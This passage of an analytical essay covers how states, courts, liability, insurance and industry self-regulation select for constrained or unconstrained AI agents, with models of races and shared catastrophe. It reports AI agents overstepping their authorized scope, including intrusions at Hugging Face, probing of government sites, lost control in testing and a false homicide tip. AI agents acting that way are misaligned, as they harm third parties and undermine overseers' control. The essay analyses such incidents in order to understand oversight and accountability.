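Developers in Alalawi and colleagues' model cannot move to another country. They suggest modelling regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands, where developers move to the bloc whose rules they like best and regulators copy more successful blocs. That would be cultural group selection, but they leave it to future work. The question was still open in 2025, when *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* had language models play the users, developers and regulators.

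### Races to the bottom and to the top

In a race to the bottom, states weaken their rules to attract or keep companies. This can happen only if companies can escape a rule by moving and still sell to the same customers. For example, if a state limits training runs only on computers inside its borders, a developer can avoid the limit by training abroad and still sell at home.

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite case, the "California effect", in *Trading Up* (1995). California set strict emission standards for cars, carmakers met them because they wanted to sell there, and other American states later adopted them. The standards apply to cars sold in the state, so carmakers can't avoid them by moving their factories. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict standard also gain if other states impose it on their competitors.

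The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on products and laws elsewhere. In her account, the effect requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, a preference for strict rules, customers who can't easily move away, and a product that is expensive to make in several versions.

The last condition matters most for AI agents. Suppose a developer earns 100, of which 20 comes from the EU, and the EU requires a constraint that lowers revenue by 3% wherever the developer applies it. Constraining its agents everywhere costs 3. Constraining them only in the EU costs 0.6, plus the cost of maintaining a second version. Leaving the EU costs 20. The developer will sell constrained agents to the whole world if a second version costs more than 2.4. A state that accounted for only 2% of revenue could not achieve this, because leaving it would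 cost only 2, less than constraining every agent.

Developers can vary an output filter or a line in the system prompt by country more easily than a limit that a model learns in training, which could require training and testing two models. For example, after the scandal over sexualized images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, the social network X blocked Grok from producing images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal. Developers are therefore more likely to apply an EU rule outside the EU if they build it into training than if they can satisfy it with a filter.

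In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They use the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, as a precedent because it changed products in several other countries and influenced other governments' laws. They expected parts of the EU's AI rules to have both effects, and to have more influence than American or Chinese regulation. In the Price equation, a developer changing its agents worldwide to comply with EU rules is transmission among agents, while another government copying the law is imitation of the state as a group.

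In 2026 the EU weakened its own example by delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

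Many European politicians and companies had complained that the Act would leave the EU further behind in AI, so the delay looks like a step in a race to the bottom. But the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, and the EU did not relax everything. Its powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, and the same amendment also banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

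This mixture may be explained by who pays the costs. The high-risk duties affect many European businesses, while those for general-purpose models mainly affect a few developers, most of them foreign. A state that competes for growth has less reason to relax rules when foreign companies pay most of the cost. This is a guess from a single case, and a second postponement after the standards are ready would be better evidence of a race to the bottom. Meanwhile, developers have no high-risk duties to build into their products worldwide, so this part of the Brussels effect is also delayed.

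### The Pentagon and Anthropic

States also select developers directly, by buying from them or excluding them. In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

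In March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, this allowed the government to bar its contractors and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

Anthropic won the first case. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop using Claude because it disliked the terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the ruling's central distinction as one between a customer who rejects a supplier's terms and a government that uses its other powers to punish the supplier.

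A government can put much more selection pressure on a developer than an ordinary customer can, because it can also make its contractors leave. Suppose a developer earns 2% of its revenue from the military and 10% from companies that also work for the military. The developer would lose 2% of its revenue if only the military stopped buying, but could lose up to 12% if the government made those companies stop too, even if they were happy with the agents.

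Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The evidence, as summarized in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The court found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

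The majority looked beyond the contract terms and concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Limits that last after handover make a constrained agent trustworthy to outsiders, but in this case they counted against the supplier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use this power against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

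Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

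The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, which went public on November 19 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker. Its shares, sold at $83, closed at $97.17 on the first day and traded near $88 the next morning, when a Pentagon official repeated on television that the company was a supply chain risk. No one knows what Anthropic would have been worth without the designation, or how many customers its stance attracted, so these figures don't measure what the designation cost. The military kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks failed, so a developer with a capable model can keep a customer for a while despite restrictions on its use.

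Like commercial buyers, armies have reason to want limits that protect them, such as requirements that an agent report truthfully and obey shutdown orders. The Pentagon objected to limits that protect other people by restricting what the user may order. Military competition between states could therefore favor agents that are very reliable toward their own side and have few limits on how they treat anyone else.

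### Restrictions on Grok

Grok had trouble with governments for the opposite reason. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. Both restored access within weeks, after receiving assurances about safeguards. xAI lost little of its market, and the main lasting change was to its product.

The EU's response took longer and covered every supplier. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* links the new ban on such systems to the outrage over Grok. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban has applied since December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep these apps from spreading on their services.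 App stores can act as a licensing system here because an app they refuse to carry reaches few customers.

Blocking one company puts pressure on it, but a rival with the same weakness gains from its absence. A ban on the conduct removes that gain because it also covers the rival, so the EU's rule should help constrained agents more than the national blocks did, if the authorities enforce it.

### Agreements and a single authority

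On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, which corresponds to a fine of zero in Alalawi and colleagues' model, so a developer that signs has no reason to comply beyond its reputation. The auditors resemble the model's regulators and would have little reason to look hard if their pay did not depend on what they found. The accord also does not bind developers in other countries.

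After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios and Reuters. The channel can help each side learn about the other's incidents. But it doesn't limit what agents may do or punish a state whose developers drop their constraints, so it leaves the competitive incentives mostly unchanged.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a much stronger form of coordination. In the 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, he argued that competition could favor kinds of minds that lack most of what people value, and that controlling this evolution would require a single authority at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its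 domain. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code whose followers favor each other, so that people benefit from joining them. Constrained agents in the earlier example benefited in a similar way when they warned each other about unconstrained ones.

A singleton could steer evolution by changing what makes variants successful. When a world has only one group at the top, no rival state can gain by offering looser rules, and the Price equation has no between-group term at that level. The share of constrained agents then depends on selection inside the singleton and on transmission, and the authority can influence both.

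A singleton's mistakes are also harder to correct because it has no competing states. Bostrom notes that when one state among many adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake it or intervene, people may leave, foreign technology may enter, and more successful societies provide a model for reform. A bad singleton faces none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. He suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Harré similarly sees an advantage in the slow spread of rules among firms, because many sets of rules are tried at the same time.

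Whether many states are safer than one depends on how far the harm from a mistake spreads. Suppose each authority has a 10% chance of adopting a disastrous policy toward AI agents. With ten independent states, there is a 65% chance that at least one does so and a one in ten billion chance that all do. If the damage stays inside the state, ten states are much safer, because the others survive and can provide examples of better policy. If one state's mistake can ruin everyone, a single authority is safer, because the risk is 10% rather than 65%. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a world authority only for mistakes that can ruin everyone, and it depends on the authority being no more prone to error than an ordinary state.

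### How fast states can select

States almost never die, so only imitation between them could keep pace with selection among AI agents. In the earlier example of a single market, unconstrained agents took about 46 months to go from a 10% share to a 90% share. For a law to spread as fast, the ratio of states with the law to states without it would have to more than triple every year. If the ratio only doubled each year, the law would take more than six years to spread that far.

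Governments have acted at very different speeds. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of the scandal, while the EU's ban on the underlying conduct took about eleven months to apply. The AI Act as a whole has been much slower. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later, and the last of the high-risk rules will not apply until August 2028. Governments move faster when the harm is visible and the remedy is simple, but the harm from dishonest or overreaching agents is often hard to see and hard to remedy.

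The small number of states is less of an obstacle than it seems because a few jurisdictions account for most AI development and use, so a rule does not need to reach 90% of the world's countries. Through the Brussels effect, one large market's rules can also change agents elsewhere before any other government has acted.

With so few states, chance plays a large part in selection between them. States also copy each other's laws before anyone knows whether they work, so a law may spread because the state that wrote it has a large market or good lawyers. The outcome can also depend on one official. If one D.C. Circuit judge had voted differently in September, the Pentagon, the world's largest military buyer, would have lost its legal basis for excluding a developer over the limits on its agents.

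## When a catastrophe penalizes the group that caused it

Constrained agents might prevail because they cause fewer disasters. On this view, a developer or state with reckless agents will eventually have a serious accident, and more careful rivals will take its customers or influence. The argument works only if the accident harms the group responsible more than its rivals.

### The own-loss condition

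The following model is an illustration, not a published result. Several groups of equal size compete, and uᵢ is the share of unconstrained agents in group i. These agents bring their group an advantage of g × uᵢ, for example through extra sales or earlier releases, but they also cause accidents. D is the loss each group could expect if every agent everywhere were unconstrained. The *own-loss share*, h, is the part of the harm that falls on the group that caused it, while the rest falls equally on all groups. If ū is the average of uᵢ over all groups, the fitness of group i is

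Wᵢ = W₀ + g uᵢ − D[h uᵢ + (1 − h)ū]

where W₀ is a group's fitness in a world without unconstrained agents. The average fitness is W₀ + (g − D)ū, and subtracting it gives

**Wᵢ − W̄ = (g − hD)(uᵢ − ū)**

Selection between groups therefore favors constraint only if hD exceeds g, although all groups together would gain from constraint whenever D exceeds g. If g is 5 and D is 20, constraint is better for the groups as a whole, but it spreads only if h exceeds 0.25. The table shows this for a reckless group with 80% unconstrained agents and a cautious group with 20%, where W₀ is 100.

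| Own-loss share | Reckless group | Cautious group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 97 | 92.5 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 94 | 92.5 |
| 0.25 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| 0 | 94 | 91 | 92.5 |

The average is the same in every row, and both groups would score 100 if they had only constrained agents. A global catastrophe would put h close to zero. At zero, D has no influence on selection, so the reckless group stays 3 points ahead whether the expected loss is 20 or 50.

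Harm to people outside all the groups, such as the victims of an intrusion, has the same effect as shared harm, because it does not change which group is ahead. But if customers leave the culprit for its competitors, as passengers can after a plane crash, the competitors gain from the accident and h can exceed 1.

Constraint can be in a group's own interest even when selection does not favor it. In the bottom row, suppose the reckless group gives up all its unconstrained agents. It loses an advantage of 4 but reduces the harm that each group suffers by 8, so its fitness rises from 94 to 98. But the cautious group's fitness rises from 91 to 99, which puts it ahead. A government would make the change if it cared about its people's welfare, but would refuse if it cared about staying ahead. With eight equal groups, each bears only an eighth of the shared harm it causes. A group that fully constrained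 its agents would then avoid 2.5 points of harm but give up 5 points, so even a government that cared about welfare would have no reason to act alone.

### Races in which everyone loses

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a payoff of zero for everyone implies that the disaster affects all firms equally. The own-loss share is therefore zero, whereas in the race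 modeled by Han and colleagues only the unsafe developer bears the risk.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable it or any other team is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth e if the project succeeds, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it wins. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

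| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and so does information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. Additional teams usually increase the danger too, but if capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability, they make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took large risks.

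The teams still take some precautions, even though a disaster would harm everyone equally, because they look ahead and want to avoid it. Selection involves no foresight. If developers merely copied whoever won the last race, they would copy a team whose gamble had succeeded, and among equally capable teams, that would be the one that took the fewest precautions.

Foresight may not be enough either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner gains a large advantage and the catastrophe is shared, players race as if the risk did not exist, however large it is, although economists usually expect waiting to become more valuable as the harm a mistake would do increases. This could happen if, for example, a rival will release an equally dangerous system next month anyway. A developer then faces the same catastrophe whether or not it waits, and its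 choice affects only whether it wins the prize. This no longer holds if waiting gives either developer time to make its system safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team's precautions do reduce the risk when that team wins, so the teams keep some precautions.

### Rare disasters

Selection can fail to favor constraint even when the group that causes an accident bears the whole loss, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose unconstrained agents let a group grow 1% faster each year but carry a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that destroys the group and harms nobody else. Constraint wins on average, because the total size of the reckless groups shrinks by about 1% a year relative to that of the cautious groups (1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99). But after ten years, 82% of the reckless groups have had no disaster, and each is about 10% larger than a cautious group that started at the same size.

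If there were 50 groups of each kind at the start, about 41 reckless ones would remain, and they would be the 41 largest groups. A newcomer who studied the most successful groups would wrongly conclude that recklessness works, unless they also counted the nine reckless groups that no longer exist.

With only a few groups, there may be no failures. If four of eight developers are reckless, there is a 78% chance that none of them has a disaster in three years and a 45% chance that none does in ten. Each reckless developer has a 50% chance of going 34 years without one. Models rarely stay at the frontier that long, so the penalty for recklessness may come well after the competition for customers is over.

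If smaller accidents have the same causes as large ones, they provide more opportunities for selection against reckless groups. If near misses are ten times as common as disasters, 89% of reckless groups will have at least one near miss within ten years. A regulator that penalizes near misses can therefore put reckless groups at a disadvantage long before most of them have a disaster.

This is the only way selection can reduce the risk of a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. With no next population, mean fitness is zero, and the Price equation, which divides by mean fitness, cannot be applied. Until the catastrophe happens, no group has suffered it, so the records of reckless groups show only their gains. Evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect reckless groups to disappear before they cause an extinction.

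### Liability and insurance

Courts can raise the own-loss share by making a group pay for the harm it does to others. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California law, in effect since January 1, 2026, that denies developers and users of AI the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without that law, a developer might avoid paying exactly when an agent exceeded its authorized scope. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has also suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. In The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, he compares AI to a tool that does what someone tells it to do, though the comparison is weakest for an agent that does something nobody told it to do.

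A stricter rule would make developers pay even when nobody can prove they were careless. According to The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*, this could shift the burden to the companies that control the safeguards and hold the evidence about a failure. Courts would first have to decide whether an agent is a product or a service, what counts as a defect in a system designed to act on its own, and which losses victims can recover.

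No rule can make a developer pay more than it owns. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 2%, the developer's expected loss is at most 2% of its value per year, however great the damage. Unconstrained agents that add 3% a year to its value would therefore spread even if the law made the developer liable for all the damage. Liability works best for accidents small enough that the developer can pay for the damage.

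Insurance can raise or lower the own-loss share. In the earlier example, reckless groups grow 1% faster and face a 2% yearly chance of ruin. If insurers charge each group according to its risk, a reckless group pays about 2% of its value every year and falls behind at once, rather than only after a rare disaster. But if insurers can't distinguish reckless groups from cautious ones, and half are reckless, every group pays 1%. The cautious groups then subsidize the reckless ones, which still grow 1% faster.

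A policy that excludes harm caused by AI leaves the loss with the insured company. This raises the own-loss share compared with a flat premium, but the loss is rare again, and the company can lose no more than its assets, so victims bear the rest. Exclusions also give merchants that use agents more reason to choose constrained ones, because their insurance will not cover an agent that lies or overreaches.

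### Industries with a shared reputation

An accident can damage the reputation of a whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that when companies fail to regulate themselves, the losses often fall on the industry and not just on the company at fault. This lowers the own-loss share but gives companies a reason to police each other.

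The chemical industry tried to do so after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

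King and Lenox tested the program with government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Members were dirtier than non-members in the same lines of business. Members also improved more slowly in two of the four main regressions, while the other two, which controlled for lasting differences between companies or facilities, showed no significant effect. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but only the non-members' improvement sped up after 1990.

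King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for protection, because membership made poor performers look like everyone else and gave a company evidence of good practice to point to after an accident. The data are also consistent with members having reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Even so, King and Lenox found no evidence in any of their regressions that joining the program made a company improve faster.

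The American nuclear industry did better after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, attributes much of the improvement in safety to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the plants' operators regulated themselves. The operators were hostages of each other because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Rees drew on more than 100 interviews, which are good evidence of how the institute worked but cannot show how safe the plants would have become without it.

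Drawing on Rees's work, King and Lenox list several reasons why INPO might have succeeded where Responsible Care failed. Fewer companies were involved, and regulation had reduced competition between them, so an operator gained less by neglecting safety. INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses reactors. INPO twice passed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

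Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, but only the nuclear operators faced a credible individual penalty. In the own-loss condition, a penalty v for unconstrained agents changes the requirement from hD > g to hD + v > g. If h is only 0.1, with g = 5 and D = 20 as before, v must exceed 3. Such an industry as a whole would gain from this penalty, but its association may be unable to impose it. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far companies can punish each other, and suggest that enforcement may require outsiders who can investigate individual companies.

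The chemical industry later moved in that direction. Its defenders said in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* also finds that effective programs use pressure from government or independent organizations and impartial checks on compliance.

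### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, and the similar incidents at Anthropic were far from catastrophes, but they give some idea of who bears the losses from an accident involving AI agents.

Some losses fell on organizations outside the competition between developers. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion, and OpenAI later notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Unless these organizations win compensation, their losses don't put OpenAI at a disadvantage to its rivals.

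OpenAI's clearest losses were delays. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts two halts to training in three months. Axios reported in August that the first, after the Hugging Face disclosure, stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks. OpenAI announced the second on September 25 and ended it on October 1. If the two pauses together delayed a release by three weeks, the model would be worth about 4% less at the rate of price decline the OECD measured. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

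But OpenAI chose to pause and to shelve the model. A less careful developer could have had the same accident and kept training, and its own-loss share would have been smaller. In the selection model, a voluntary pause is therefore closer to the cost of being constrained than to a penalty for recklessness. It is a penalty only if customers, courts or regulators would have hurt a developer more for carrying on.

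The legal costs are still uncertain. On September 29, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the nonprofit's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Bot Mutiny reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on November 16, accusing the company of misleading the public and endangering it with unsafe tests. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but those cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users (AP, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), so they are not a cost of the intrusions.

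IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court had yet ruled on Bonta's claims. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a penalty of 1% of revenue would require 80,000 violations at $2,500 each. A court could count violations differently, for instance one for every customer misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more than the penalties because it would remove the gain g directly.

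OpenAI's rivals also bore some of the burden. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, in an inquiry that began before the Hugging Face disclosure. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency has demanded documents from both companies about security incidents and safeguards. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the investigation without saying whether it had found any violation. While the inquiry lasts, it burdens every developer under investigation, much as Bhopal burdened every chemical company. Penalties would raise the own-loss share only if they depended on what each developer had done. Anthropic is also answering for its own agents' conduct, including, according to Engadget, attempts to access government sites and a false homicide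 tip to the Philadelphia police.

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the state is singling the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. Selection between developers requires singling out the culprit, but the objection has merit if other developers with similar records face no suit, because the penalty would then depend more on publicity than on conduct.

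It could also discourage developers from being honest about accidents, and Bonta's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. Suppose a developer loses 10 units when an incident becomes public, and outsiders would discover only one incident in five. A developer that searches its records and reports everything loses 10 per incident, while one that never looks loses 2 on average. To remove that advantage, the penalty for an unreported incident that outsiders discover would have to be at least 50.

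Independent inspections would reduce dependence on self-reporting. The Straits Times reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The reviewers cannot impose penalties based on what they learn. The FTC, which can take companies to court but has to obtain the information first, reportedly plans to seek testimony from METR's researchers. That would resemble the arrangement between INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, except that OpenAI and Anthropic have used METR to evaluate their incidents by choice and may stop doing so if its findings become evidence against them.
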